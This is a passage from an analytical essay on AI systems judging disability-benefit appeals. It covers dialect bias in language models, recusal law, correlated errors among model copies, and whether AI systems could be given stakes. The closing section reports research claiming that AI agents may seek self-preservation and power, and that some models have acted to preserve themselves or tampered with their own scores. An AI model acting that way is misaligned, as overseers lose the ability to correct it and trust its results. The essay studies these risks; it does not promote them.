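Those models are long out of date. The trials were also very artificial, since happiness after a bad dream is no evidence of a crime and the right conviction rate was zero for both groups. The trials show how dialect can affect a decision when a model has nothing else to base it on.

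Later tests suggest that the prejudice has not gone away. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate pairs of tweets on 12 traits. The tweets in each of the 2,019 pairs had the same meaning, but one was in African American English. The models generally rated that version worse, and the gap usually grew when both versions appeared together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 52% larger in that condition. This would be worrying if it also happened when an agency asked a model to rank claimants, but it may not, because claimants tell different stories. The paired tweets had the same message, so the models may have based their ratings on dialect because there was little else to rate.

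The 12 traits did not include honesty, and some of the largest gaps were for articulation, incoherence and sophistication, which are partly judgments about the writing. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) did ask about trust. In one condition, where the model had to reason step by step, it answered yes 14 times out of 15 for speakers of standard English, but only twice out of 15 for speakers of African American English. These samples are small, and this was one of the worst results. The same instruction reduced bias in two other models.

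Abdullah and Orji looked at the probabilities that ten models assigned to words describing a possible tenant, neighbour or flatmate. The models tended to give "trustworthy" and "reliable" lower probabilities for tenants who wrote in African American English, and "corrupt" rose most for tenants who wrote in Nigerian Pidgin. However, the average effects were small, only modestly larger than those from changing trivial details such as whether a person likes red or blue. For Nigerian Pidgin, "reliable" rose more than "unreliable", so part of the effect may come from the models handling unfamiliar text poorly. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) also found bias in every model it tested, including in the models' decisions.

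The test closest to an agency's work had more reassuring results about how AI systems treat different groups. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two language models rewrite 1,000 real complaints about American financial companies, each in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, places, levels of education and social classes. Three AI systems then decided what the company should do. They were slightly more generous to older, better educated and higher-class styles, but no gap in how often they awarded money exceeded half a percentage point. They responded at least 49 times as strongly to changes in the relevant facts as to changes in style.

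Writing style still changed some individual decisions. If two people had sent the same complaint in different styles, the chance that only one would have got money was 2.6% to 6.3%, depending on the system. Group averages hide this because a change of style helps some people and harms others. Some rewrites altered a fact by mistake, but the instability remained after Priest removed the rewrites that two other models had flagged.

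Priest did not test African American English, so the study doesn't contradict Hofmann and colleagues. The results may also differ because a complaint contains dates, charges and sometimes proof of a bank's error, while Hofmann's defendants had only a tweet. Mrs Hallam's file falls between the two. It contains plenty of facts about her work and her doctors, but a judge has to rely heavily on her words to decide the main question, which is how much pain she is in. Her way of speaking could do the most harm on that question. It could also lead to errors in the transcript before any model reads the file. Abdullah and Orji cite a study in which court transcribers often misrecorded testimony in African American English.

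### Changing the words or the model

An agency could have one model rewrite every statement in the same plain style before another model judges it. When Priest tried this, the gap in how often GPT-4o-mini awarded money fell from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points between college and high-school styles, and from 0.80 to 0.42 between social classes. Another system's age and education gaps reversed, slightly favouring younger and less educated styles. Individual decisions became no more stable, probably because the plain version is just another wording that can affect the decision.

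Amsterdam had a similar surprise with a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other people. Developers adjusted the training data, but in a live trial the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, so the city abandoned it.

Rewriting also poses a particular problem for someone describing pain. Priest's plain versions were less emotional than the originals, and at least one of two checking models flagged a material change of fact in 6.5% of the rewrites. If Mrs Hallam wrote that she had cried on the bathroom floor because she could not get up, replacing that with "reduced mobility" would remove much of her evidence.

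Developers can change the model instead. Kondapally and colleagues trained one to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard English version. The gaps between the two scores shrank for some traits and grew for others, and the training helped less reliably when the model was given both versions together. A model that scored every dialect equally could still disbelieve everyone whose scans show nothing.

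### A model taught by people in pain

Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than other patients whose X-rays radiologists have graded as equally severe. In 2021 Emma Pierson and colleagues used machine learning to investigate whether doctors had been missing something that could explain the difference. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, some people had wondered whether factors outside the knee, such as stress, were making the pain worse.

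Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network on knee X-rays, using the patients' own pain scores as labels instead of the radiologists' grades. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* reports that the training data covered 2,877 people aged 45 to 79 who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. The researchers then tested the network on another 1,295 people.

The researchers measured how much of the racial gap in pain remained after allowing for the severity of the damage. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the gap, and the network's predictions accounted for 43%. If Black patients' pain scores were on average 10 points worse than other patients', comparing patients with the same grade would leave a gap of 9.1 points, while comparing those with the same prediction would leave 5.7. Results were similar for poorer and less educated patients.

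The X-rays therefore contained signs of pain that the usual grades left out. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* goes too far when it describes the racial disparities as eliminated, since more than half of the gap remained. Saying that the network beat the radiologists is also a little unfair, because they had graded visible damage and not tried to predict pain. Still, those grades influence who is offered a new knee, so patients whose pain isn't reflected in them may go without surgery.

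This result complicates the claim that a judge has to know pain from experience. The radiologists had presumably all been in pain, but the network, which had no such experience, did better because people with painful knees had supplied its labels. The variety of those people also mattered, since the network became worse at explaining the gaps when the researchers removed Black, poorer or less educated patients from the training data, even with the total number of patients unchanged.

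The same kind of technology does not always bring the same benefit. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that systems reading chest X-rays were more likely to label ill patients as healthy if those patients belonged to under-served groups, such as Black or female patients. *Assessing Pain Research* calls Pierson and colleagues' result uncommon in machine learning, which more often preserves or worsens existing disparities.

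A similar network might be possible for backs, but it wouldn't necessarily vindicate Mrs Hallam. The network predicts how much pain people with a certain kind of X-ray tend to report. A particular patient can be in much more pain than that without her X-ray showing it. If an agency refused her claim because a model predicted mild pain, it would be using other patients' reports to overrule hers. It is safer to let a high prediction support a claimant whom an assessor doubts, and not to count a low one against her.

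### Whose labels count

Patients are the obvious people to ask about their own pain, but it is less clear who should judge whether a message is insulting, or whether sitting calmly should count against a claimant. In 2022 Maarten Sap and colleagues had Americans rate how toxic online posts were. Raters who held more racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A moderation system trained on those raters' labels might delete a Black woman's complaint about her landlord and leave up the abuse she got in reply.

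Developers usually combine such ratings by majority vote, which hides the disagreement. In the same year Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed an alternative called jury learning. Their system learns to predict how each rater would judge a new post. The developer decides what sort of people should sit on a jury and how many seats each group gets. The system then draws raters who fit, predicts their judgments and combines them into a verdict. When people who moderate online discussions chose their own juries, 14% of the verdicts changed.

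Suppose an agency asks 1,000 people whether sitting calmly through an interview should count against a claimant, and 100 of them have chronic pain. Eighty of those 100 say no, while 700 of the other 900 say yes. Yes wins a simple vote by 720 to 280. If people with chronic pain get eight of the twelve seats on a jury, about seven jurors on average will say no, and the verdict will usually be no.

Jury learning therefore stops a majority from automatically outvoting the people who know most about a subject, and it requires someone to state whose judgment the system follows. But the agency could just as easily give the eight seats to its own assessors. Standpoint theorists would add that having chronic pain doesn't by itself give a juror a critical understanding of the benefits system. Predicting individuals' judgments should avoid some of the flattening that Wang and colleagues found when models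 represented whole groups, but a predicted juror still cannot ask Mrs Hallam how she was the next day.

Murray-Rust and colleagues describe a proposal by Arzberger and colleagues that could help with choosing jurors. Raters would note how their own position influenced each label. A developer could then distinguish a rater who remembers sitting through such an interview from one who is guessing.

People who notice that an AI system is wrong may also not be believed. For *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) interviewed 75 technologists, including engineers, researchers and activists. Ethical complaints gained some legitimacy when people backed them with measurements or automated tools, but complaints based on personal experience often did not. Measurements can be very useful, as they were for patients with painful knees. But a developer with a bad back who says that the agency's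 model misjudges pain may not be taken seriously until somebody measures the problem, and the agency may never pay for that. Widder suggests that technical assessments should state their limits clearly. An audit of the agency's model could state, for example, that the auditors compared dialects but never checked whether the model discounts reports of pain from people whose scans show nothing.

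## How courts handle judges who share a party's experience

If the agency's lawyer found out about Judge Adair's years of chronic pain, he might ask her to step aside from the case, or recuse herself. In Britain, Canada or the United States, his request would almost certainly fail. But Adair would have to leave a case if she owned shares in one of the companies involved, even if she had forgotten about them.

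### Judging one's own cause

The rule about shares is part of an older rule that no one may judge their own case. Lord Browne-Wilkinson (1999) distinguished two versions of it in *Pinochet (No 2)*, a decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. If judges are parties to a case or stand to gain money from it, the rule disqualifies them automatically, whether or not the money influenced them. Judges with some other connection, such as a friendship with one side, must step aside only if the connection gives people reason to suspect bias.

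The standard example of the automatic rule dates from 1852. Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, had upheld a ruling in favour of a canal company in which he held many shares. He had forgotten about them, so they can hardly have influenced him, but the House of Lords set his decision aside anyway. A rule this strict removes some judges who would have been fair, but it means courts don't have to work out whether a judge was actually influenced.

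*Pinochet (No 2)* extended the automatic rule beyond money. Augusto Pinochet had ruled Chile from 1973 to 1990, and Spain wanted Britain to extradite him for torture and murder. In November 1998 the House of Lords decided three to two that he had no immunity as a former head of state. Amnesty International, the human rights organisation, had joined the case to argue for that result. Lord Hoffmann, one of the three judges in the majority, was the unpaid chairman of a charity that Amnesty controlled. Pinochet's lawyers did not accuse Hoffmann of actual bias.

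Browne-Wilkinson held that the automatic rule covered Hoffmann, because a judge's decision can advance a cause as well as earn him money. The House of Lords set the ruling aside, and a new panel heard the appeal again. But Browne-Wilkinson emphasised that the facts were unusual. Amnesty had joined the appeal as a party to argue for a particular result, and Hoffmann was a director of a closely allied charity that shared its aims. In other circumstances, judges who help run charities could still hear cases about charities.

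According to an article in the New Law Journal, the use of the automatic rule was surprising, and a real danger of bias probably could not have been shown under the other version. Hoffmann was not a member of Amnesty and had played no part in its work on the case. But many people care more about their causes than about a few shares, so it would be odd for the automatic rule to cover only shares.

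Having had chronic pain is neither a financial interest nor a cause. Adair would have to step aside if she chaired a back-pain charity that had joined the appeal to argue for Mrs Hallam. She could stay if she only gave the charity ten pounds a month and it had no part in the appeal.

### Judges who resemble one side

In 1974 twelve black plaintiffs were suing a union of operating engineers and two contractors' associations in Philadelphia for race discrimination. The defendants asked the judge, Leon Higginbotham, to withdraw. They objected that he was black, that he would decide the case without a jury, and that he had recently told a meeting of black historians that they could not rely on the Supreme Court alone to improve race relations. They also complained that he had said "we" in his speech.

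Higginbotham (1974) refused to disqualify himself in *Commonwealth of Pa. v. Local U. 542, Int. U. of Op. Eng*, because the law required evidence of personal bias for or against a party, and a judge's background and associations did not count. He contrasted his own speech with the remarks of Judge Landis, who had said that German-Americans' hearts were "reeking with disloyalty" when he was about to try some of them for espionage. The Supreme Court found those remarks enough to remove Landis. A judge can therefore be disqualified for hostility towards a party's group, but not for belonging to the other party's group.

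Higginbotham also accused the defendants of a double standard. Felix Frankfurter helped draft a law on labour disputes and later wrote a leading Supreme Court opinion interpreting it, and nobody thought his expertise disqualified him. Black lawyers had argued almost exclusively before white judges for more than a century without asking them to withdraw from cases about race. The union's own lawyers had appeared before Higginbotham hundreds of times, often for black seamen whose testimony he might have to weigh against a white officer's.

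He asked whether black judges should be "robots" cut off from their heritage, and assumed the answer was no. A litigant today might ask for a machine to judge the case, but a language model would have been trained on a great deal of writing about the same history, including writing by people on both sides of it.

Higginbotham ruled on the complaint about himself, but American procedure required him to accept the defendants' factual claims as true and decide only whether they would be enough to disqualify him.

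A year later, Constance Baker Motley faced a similar request in a sex discrimination case. A woman was suing Sullivan & Cromwell, a large New York law firm that had turned her down for a job as a lawyer. The firm said that Motley identified with victims of discrimination. She had spent much of her career representing black people in civil rights cases, and had been a woman lawyer herself. In *Blank v. Sullivan & Cromwell*, Motley (1975) replied that every judge on her court had been a lawyer and was "of a sex", so if these facts were enough to disqualify a judge, none of them could hear the case. She added that she had ruled against plaintiffs in other civil rights cases.

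Motley's argument shows that a court cannot disqualify judges simply because of their sex or career, though these may still affect how they decide. Supporters of judges who share a party's experience have sometimes felt they had to deny any such effect. *Identity Matters* (Brown-Nagin, 2017) quotes a senator who assured people in 1966 that he had never seen Motley's "great humanitarian instinct" disturb her judgment.

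The objection to Judge Vaughn Walker came closer to identifying a personal stake in the outcome. In 2010 he struck down Proposition 8, California's ban on same-sex marriage. After retiring, he said that he was gay and had been in a relationship for ten years. The ban's defenders asked another judge, James Ware, to set aside the ruling. They said their objection was that Walker might want to marry his partner and had ruled on whether he could, not that he was gay.

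The relevant law disqualifies a judge who has any financial interest in the case, but it disqualifies a judge with another kind of interest only if the result could "substantially" affect that interest. Ware (2011), in *Perry et al v. Schwarzenegger et al*, held that belonging to a group the decision would affect was not enough to disqualify Judge Walker. Otherwise, judges from minorities would have to withdraw from most civil rights cases. Ware also didn't want courts to investigate whether a judge "fervently" or only "lukewarmly" hoped to marry.

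Ware went further and said that everyone has an equal stake in whether a law violates a fundamental right. Everyone may have an equal stake in a correct decision, but a couple who want to marry clearly have more to gain from a favourable one. In an interview with KQED, the law professor Vik Amar asked what would have happened if Walker had publicly said that he wanted to get married. Ware's point about speculation would then have been much weaker, but his worry about minority judges would remain. The other side would also still have a problem, because some people supported the ban in the belief that it protected existing marriages. If they were right, a married heterosexual judge had an interest in the case too.

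In England, the Court of Appeal said in 1999 that it could not imagine a sound objection to a judge based on religion, ethnic origin, sex, age, class or sexual orientation. But in one of the cases before it, the court ordered a new trial because a part-time judge in an injury claim had published articles strongly criticising insurers. If Adair had written that benefits agencies always disbelieve people in pain, the agency would have a much better ground for objecting to her than her medical history.

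### Using experience to weigh evidence

A judge who is allowed to hear a case still has to decide how much of her experience to bring to it. The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. R.D.S.* (1997) concerned a Black teenager accused of assaulting a white police officer in Halifax, Nova Scotia. They were the only witnesses. Judge Corrine Sparks acquitted the boy because his evidence left her with a reasonable doubt. According to LEAF, a women's legal organisation that took part in the appeal, she was then the only Black judge in the province.

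When the prosecutor suggested that the officer had no reason to lie, Sparks replied that police officers had been known to mislead the court and to overreact, particularly with non-white groups. She added that she was not saying this officer had done so. The prosecution appealed, and a higher court ordered a new trial. The Nova Scotia Court of Appeal upheld that order in *R. v. R.D.S.* (Flinn, 1995), with one of the three judges dissenting.

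Six of the nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada restored the acquittal. Four of them thought Judge Sparks had shown proper awareness of the community she worked in. The other two called her remarks unfortunate and unnecessary, but accepted that they had not affected her earlier findings about who was telling the truth. The Court required a real likelihood of bias, not mere suspicion, in the eyes of a reasonable person who knew the circumstances, including the social ones.

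The three dissenters thought she had stereotyped the officer. Slaw's *Revisiting R v. S. (R.D.), 1997* quotes their warning: "Life experience is not a substitute for evidence". In *Redressing the Imbalances*, Devlin and Pothier (2018) argue that the dissenters set up a false choice between deciding on evidence and deciding on generalisations. They seem to be right. A judge who has only two conflicting witnesses needs some view of how people behave, and the belief that police officers have no reason to lie is also a generalisation.

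The dissenters' warning is still useful in Mrs Hallam's case. Adair may rely on what she knows about hiding pain to treat the assessor's note as weak evidence, or to ask about the day after the interview. But she would be wrong to conclude that Mrs Hallam's pain was severe because her own had been. She would in effect be giving evidence about her own back pain, and the agency's lawyer could not cross-examine her on it.

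### Juries and members chosen for their experience

Courts need juries that represent the community but exclude people involved in the case. They first draw potential jurors from a list that should cover the whole community. In 1975 the US Supreme Court rejected a Louisiana system that left out women unless they volunteered. Courts then remove individuals, such as the victim's brother or someone who says she could never believe a police officer.

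American courts often ask prospective jurors about their experiences, and may excuse a burglary victim from a burglary trial. A judge who had been the victim of a burglary would not normally have to step aside. One justification is that judges have training and usually give reasons that a higher court can check, while jurors only announce a verdict.

In *R. v. Williams* (1998), lawyers for an Aboriginal man accused of robbery wanted to ask prospective jurors whether racial prejudice might affect their verdict. The Supreme Court of Canada decided that they should have been allowed to. As in Higginbotham's case, the concern was hostility to the accused's group, not membership of any particular group.

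The racial makeup of a jury pool can make a large difference to verdicts. In a 2012 paper, Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson studied felony trials in two Florida counties. When the jury pool was all white, juries convicted black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white ones. When the pool included at least one black person, the gap disappeared, though often that person did not serve on the jury. One explanation is that lawyers then used their limited objections to potential jurors differently, which changed which white people served.

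Some tribunals choose members for their experience. In Britain, the panel that hears appeals about Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, normally consists of a judge, a doctor and someone who is disabled or works with disabled people. Employment tribunals can include members with a background in management or in representing workers.

In 2006 the House of Lords considered an objection to such a panel from a claimant, Mrs Gillies, because its doctor also wrote medical reports for the benefits agency. The court found no appearance of bias, since a well-informed observer would regard the doctor as an independent professional whose experience was useful. A claimant might reasonably feel less sure, but the other two members can question the doctor's view in private, and the doctor can question theirs, an advantage over leaving one experienced judge to decide alone.

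### What judges' lives do to their rulings

Recusal law assumes that judges with different backgrounds can all decide fairly. Researchers have tested whether these judges decide differently, which isn't quite the same as testing whether they decide fairly.

In 2010 Christina Boyd, Lee Epstein and Andrew Martin compared men's and women's votes in American federal appeal courts, where judges usually sit in threes. They matched votes by men and women who were similar in other ways, including ideology, and whose cases were similar. This kept the effect of sex separate from that of politics, since Democratic presidents had appointed a larger share of the women than of the men. They found a consistent difference in only one of 13 areas of law, sex discrimination. Men were about 10 percentage points less likely than women to vote for the person who claimed discrimination. A man also became roughly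 12 to 14 points more likely to vote for that person if a woman was on his panel.

The researchers thought the results fitted the idea that women had useful information about discrimination at work and that male colleagues learned from it. That would explain why the difference appeared in only one area. But men may also have changed their votes to avoid an argument. Nobody knows how many of the claims deserved to succeed, so the 10-point difference could mean that men dismissed good claims, that women accepted bad ones, or both.

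Matthew Knepper's later study of American trial courts supports the basic finding. Women who claimed sex discrimination at work were more likely to settle and receive compensation when the court assigned their case to a female judge.

In 2015 Adam Glynn and Maya Sen looked for a similar effect from judges' children. A child's sex is mostly chance, so judges with the same number of children but different numbers of daughters make a good comparison. Glynn and Sen used 224 federal appeal judges and nearly a thousand cases on issues such as sex discrimination and abortion. Judges with at least one daughter took the side that Glynn and Sen classified as feminist about 7 percentage points more often than judges with only sons. The effect came mainly from men appointed by Republican presidents.

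They interpreted this as evidence that empathy affects judges' decisions. But a father may learn from his daughter how employers treat women, or he may want the law to protect her, and either could lead to the same votes. What he learns from her would count as knowledge, while his wish to protect her is something close to a stake. The finding also needs repeating with other judges. A 2008 study by Ebonya Washington found that members of the US Congress with more daughters voted more liberally, particularly on reproductive rights, but Mia Costa and colleagues found little sign of this in later Congresses.

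In a 2011 study of Israeli small claims courts between 2000 and 2004, Moses Shayo and Asaf Zussman found that claims were 17 to 20% more likely to succeed if the judge and the plaintiff belonged to the same ethnic group. Chance largely determined whether an Arab or a Jewish judge heard a case. The bias was stronger where terrorist attacks near the court had killed more people in the previous year, although the disputes were about things like unpaid bills. The study shows that Arab and Jewish judges decided cases differently, but not which group was unfair. In 2017 Shayo and Zussman reported that the effect of the violence lasted into much calmer years.

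Studies elsewhere have not found that judges generally favour their own group. Briggs Depew, Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan studied young offenders in one American state and reported in 2017 that judges were harsher to those of their own race. Elliott Ash and colleagues used more than 5 million Indian criminal cases and found that judges treated defendants of their own sex or religion almost the same as other defendants. They also found a small religious bias during Ramadan, when people may be more conscious of religion.

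It would be hard to predict from these studies whether Adair would favour Mrs Hallam. The Israeli result is a poor guide because having a bad back doesn't usually put someone on one side of a violent conflict. The harsher treatment of young offenders, like the laboratory work on compassion, shows that resembling a judge can also harm a person.

### When two errors cancel

A panel with both Adair and Brandt might do better than either alone. Suppose judges score Mrs Hallam's pain from 0 to 100, the correct score is 60, and she wins with 50 or more. Adair sees her old self in Mrs Hallam and gives 72, which is 12 too high. Brandt doesn't realise what years of pain are like and gives 40, which is 20 too low. Their average is 56, which is 4 too low, and Mrs Hallam wins.

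| Panel | Scores | Average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adair and Brandt | 72 and 40 | 56 | −4 |
| Adair and a well-informed Brandt | 72 and 60 | 66 | +6 |
| Two judges who make Brandt's mistake | 40 and 40 | 40 | −20 |

The second row shows that the good result was partly luck. If Brandt read enough about back pain to score it correctly, he would be a better judge, but the average would be further from the truth because nothing would offset Adair's partiality. Real panels also discuss a case before they decide, so Adair can tell Brandt what he doesn't know about back pain, and he can ask her whether she would say the same about a claimant she disliked.

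In the third row, a second judge corrects nothing. This can happen on any human panel whose members have had similar lives, and it is always a risk on a panel made up of copies of one language model. Suppose each copy makes Brandt's mistake and its score also varies a little between runs. Copy *i* gives a score of 60 + *b* + *e*_i, where *b* is the shared error and *e*_i is the random part. If the random parts are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, their average over *n* copies has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*, but *b* stays the same however many copies are averaged.

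With *b* = −20 and σ = 6, one copy would score around 40. If the variation followed a bell curve, that copy would reach 50 about one time in twenty. The average of nine copies has a standard deviation of 2 and would almost never reach 50, so adding copies makes the wrong decision more likely. An official who saw nine scores close to 40 might also take their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

Using models from different companies should help, but only somewhat. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. An agency could also tell one copy of a model to judge as someone who has had chronic pain would. That might change the copy's score, but it would not give it any evidence that the other copies lacked.

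### Where AI helps to decide disputes

Courts mostly use AI to help the people who decide cases. In 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Colombia, asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child's health insurer should waive charges for therapy, and included its answers in his ruling. Colombia's Constitutional Court later said judges may use such tools, but not to replace their own reasoning. In a British tax case in 2025, Judge Christopher McNall disclosed that he had used AI to summarise documents, and said the decision was his own. In China, a court in Shenzhen uses a language model to help draft judgments, though the country's highest court has said AI must not decide cases in place of judges.

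Private bodies have gone further. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only in writing. The system drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews and can change. For years, eBay has used software, mostly following fixed rules, to settle many disputes between buyers and sellers without human review.

In 2025 Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o the materials from an earlier experiment in which about thirty American federal judges decided a war crimes appeal. The experiment varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent supported him. The judges had responded more to sympathy than to precedent, while GPT-4o followed precedent and was little affected by sympathy. People who want judges to apply the law strictly would prefer the model, but the experiment used a single invented case and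 the model is old.

### A model judging its maker

Suppose the agency bought its claims-assessment software from the company that also made the model hearing Mrs Hallam's appeal. She argues that the software misjudged her. If she wins, other claimants may win too, and the company could lose its contract.

The model owns no shares and, as far as anybody knows, has no preference about the result. But the company could not judge the appeal itself, so the question is whether its model is separate enough from it. Browne-Wilkinson refused to treat Hoffmann as if he were Amnesty, since Hoffmann was a different person in law and took no part in running it, but he still disqualified him. A model isn't a person in law, and the company trained it to give the answers it gives. The case for automatic disqualification is therefore stronger than it was against Hoffmann, and nobody would need to prove that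 the company had tampered with the model.

The other version of the rule would probably give the same result, because a reasonable observer who knew about the contract would suspect bias. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that some models rated their own summaries above others that people judged equally good. That finding concerns writing style rather than a company's profits, and newer models may differ. An auditor could test for company bias more directly by replacing the company's name in the file with a competitor's. An unchanged result would suggest that the name had no effect, but the model might still apply the same standard as the assessment software for what counts as evidence of pain.

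Defining a disqualifying interest too broadly could exclude every AI model from some cases, because every AI company has something to gain from court decisions that favour AI companies in general, for example on copyright. The US Supreme Court ruled on a dispute about federal judges' pay in 1980 because every federal judge had the same interest and somebody had to decide. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model while a human judge is free to hear the case.

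However, some complaints about a model would fail under Motley's argument. The agency could reasonably object if the model's developer had trained it to favour claimants, but not just because the model had read thousands of posts by people with bad backs, since any judge has learned about pain from someone.

A party may also waive an objection and accept a judge who has an interest. But Browne-Wilkinson held that Pinochet had not waived his, because a party must know all the facts to do so, and his lawyers had not known that Hoffmann was a director. Before Mrs Hallam could agree to the model, the tribunal would have to tell her who made it and what else that company sells to the agency.

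## What would happen if AI systems had stakes of their own

The model hearing Mrs Hallam's appeal has nothing to lose, but its developers could give it any of four kinds of stake.

| Kind of stake | What happens if the model wrongly refuses Mrs Hallam |
|---|---|
| Simulated | Nothing, though a prompt told it to imagine being accountable |
| Functional | The tribunal cuts its computing allowance, and it stops working if the allowance runs out |
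| Financial or legal | It pays her compensation from its own account |
| Felt | The loss hurts |

One penalty can be of several kinds, since losing computing time would also be a felt stake if the model minded.

Stakes would give an AI system this kind of moral knowledge only if it felt them, and the feeling would have to be something like pain. A machine that felt vaguely uneasy when its allowance ran low would still know little about back pain.

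Whether giving an AI system a stake would satisfy the weighing claim depends on which argument is used to support the claim. Taleb's argument that stakes make people work carefully requires only a penalty that changes the model's behaviour, so a functional or financial stake might be enough. The constitutive argument requires the model to care about something, and a model could have a functional stake without caring about anything, just as a bacterium does.

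None of the four would satisfy Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, because a model with a bank account would still never need to apply for a disability benefit. If authority depends on answering for a decision, legal liability would partly meet that condition. But on Darwall's account, the model would also have to recognise that Mrs Hallam has a claim on it.

### Asking a model to imagine a stake

In *Skin-in-the-Game*, Sel, Shanmugasundaram and colleagues (2024) tried imaginary stakes, the easiest kind to give a model. They first prompted a model to list everyone involved in a situation and imagine being the main character. They then had it consider that character's motives and the possible consequences for each person. Next, the model had to imagine being each person in turn and assess how much the action would affect them. Finally, it had to estimate the likelihood of the best and worst outcomes,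 summarise its findings and give a verdict.

With this approach, GPT-4's accuracy on 400 multiple-choice questions about whether people in everyday situations had acted wrongly rose from 78% to 86%. The accuracy of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 42% to 71%. The scores measure agreement with an answer key. Both models are old, and since the stronger one gained less, current models may gain less still.

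The improvement probably did not come from an imagined stake. Sel and colleagues say that they "do not actually hold LLMs accountable", and none of their six main prompts mentions a penalty for a wrong answer. When they put all the questions into a single prompt, accuracy fell to 20%, worse than with no special prompting, although the model was imagining the same things. Working through the questions one at a time evidently mattered a great deal. Having the model imagine each person's position also brought one of the larger gains, but just asking it how the action affects each person might have worked as well.

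### Machines that must keep themselves going

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019), the latter the neurologist who described Elliot, looked for conditions under which machines might "care about what they do or think". They start from homeostasis, by which living things keep their temperature, energy and so on within the limits they need to survive. A robot that people keep charged and repaired has no need of feelings, as Science News explains in *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*. Man and Damasio would build one from soft materials full of sensors, so that a cut in its skin could threaten what is inside. It would learn to connect events around it with changes in its own condition, and work out for itself how to stay safe.

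A robot that protects its own working state would have a functional stake, but not necessarily a felt one. A laptop that dims its screen when its battery runs low does the same, and few people think it feels anything. Man and Damasio don't expect self-preservation alone to make a robot kind. They think it would behave ethically if it had genuine feelings and an "obligatory link" tied those feelings to other people's.

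Yoshida and Man tested a simple version of this link with computer simulations in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). Two agents each had an energy level that was either high or low. One controlled the food and could eat it or pass it to its partner. When this agent learned only to keep its own energy high, it rarely shared, even if it could see that its partner's energy was low. It shared reliably only when the researchers made its partner's need count as part of its own.

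In that version, the agent tried to reduce *D* = *D*_self + 0.5 × *D*_partner. Each agent's own *D* is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. If only the partner is low, passing the food cuts the total from 1.55 to 0.08. If both are low, eating cuts the total from 4.49 to 1.55, while sharing cuts it only to 3.02, so the agent does better to feed itself first. If the partner's *D* had a weight of 1 instead of 0.5, eating and sharing would be equally good. The researchers chose the weight, so the agent's own vulnerability didn't determine how much its partner counted.

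In a further experiment, the agent had to infer its partner's energy from an outward expression. It learned how its own energy affected its expression and assumed its partner worked the same way. This succeeded because the researchers had given both agents the same way of showing their state. A robot that always winced when damaged, and assumed Mrs Hallam did too, would take her calm face as a sign that she was well.

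Asada (2019), in *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind of Robots*, starts from pain instead of survival. A robot with an artificial pain system would learn what hurts it and what brings relief. A mirror system, which responds to other people's experiences as it does to the robot's own, would then let it share their pain. The robot would remember what had relieved its own pain and do the same for them. Asada thinks a basic morality could develop this way.

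So far Asada and his colleagues have built a touch sensor that can distinguish rubbing from a hammer blow. Asada calls the moral behaviour "a story of fantasy" for now. Yue (2022), in *The Making of Imago Hominis*, objects that Asada has no evidence that a robot would feel pain or become aware of anyone else's.

Another difficulty is that the sensor so far registers only where and how strong a pain is. Asada separates the brain pathway that does this from the one that makes pain unpleasant. In a brain-imaging study he cites, people who saw a loved one in pain responded with the parts linked to unpleasantness but not with those that register location and strength. Even a system with both pathways might not be enough, since the surgeons who operated on infants without pain relief had both.

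### Giving a model money to lose

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", who would have to pay for any damage they caused. In 2024 the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed letting advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. They hope this would make people safer, because a system that gained from trading with humans would have a reason not to fight them.

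A fine can influence only a system that tends to protect its money. Giving a language model a bank account would not change how it decided Mrs Hallam's appeal unless its developers trained it to maintain the balance. If its owner refilled the account after every fine, the owner would have the stake. If nobody refilled it, the model might have too little left to pay any compensation she won. Véliz's worry that designers will escape blame applies here too.

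The model could also learn the wrong lesson from the fines. Suppose the tribunal fines it £1,000 whenever a higher court overturns its decision, and the higher court is always right. Claimants challenge only 20% of wrong refusals, because many claimants are too ill or tired to appeal, while the agency challenges 80% of wrong awards. The model estimates a 75% chance that Mrs Hallam is entitled to the benefit.

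- If it refuses her, its expected fine is 0.75 × 0.20 × £1,000 = £150.
- If it allows her appeal, its expected fine is 0.25 × 0.80 × £1,000 = £200.

A model that cared only about its money would refuse her until it was more than 80% sure she was entitled. The tribunal could remove this bias by checking a random sample of all decisions, including those nobody had challenged, but the model would then have a reason to please whoever checked its decisions.

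### How a wish to survive could corrupt a judge

A stake in survival could affect far more decisions than a fine, because a system can pursue almost any goal better if it keeps running. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that AI agents are therefore likely to seek self-preservation and power even if their original goal was harmless. They and others cite evidence that some models have already acted to preserve themselves or tried to interfere with their own scores. Man and Damasio would deliberately give machines the goal of self-preservation.

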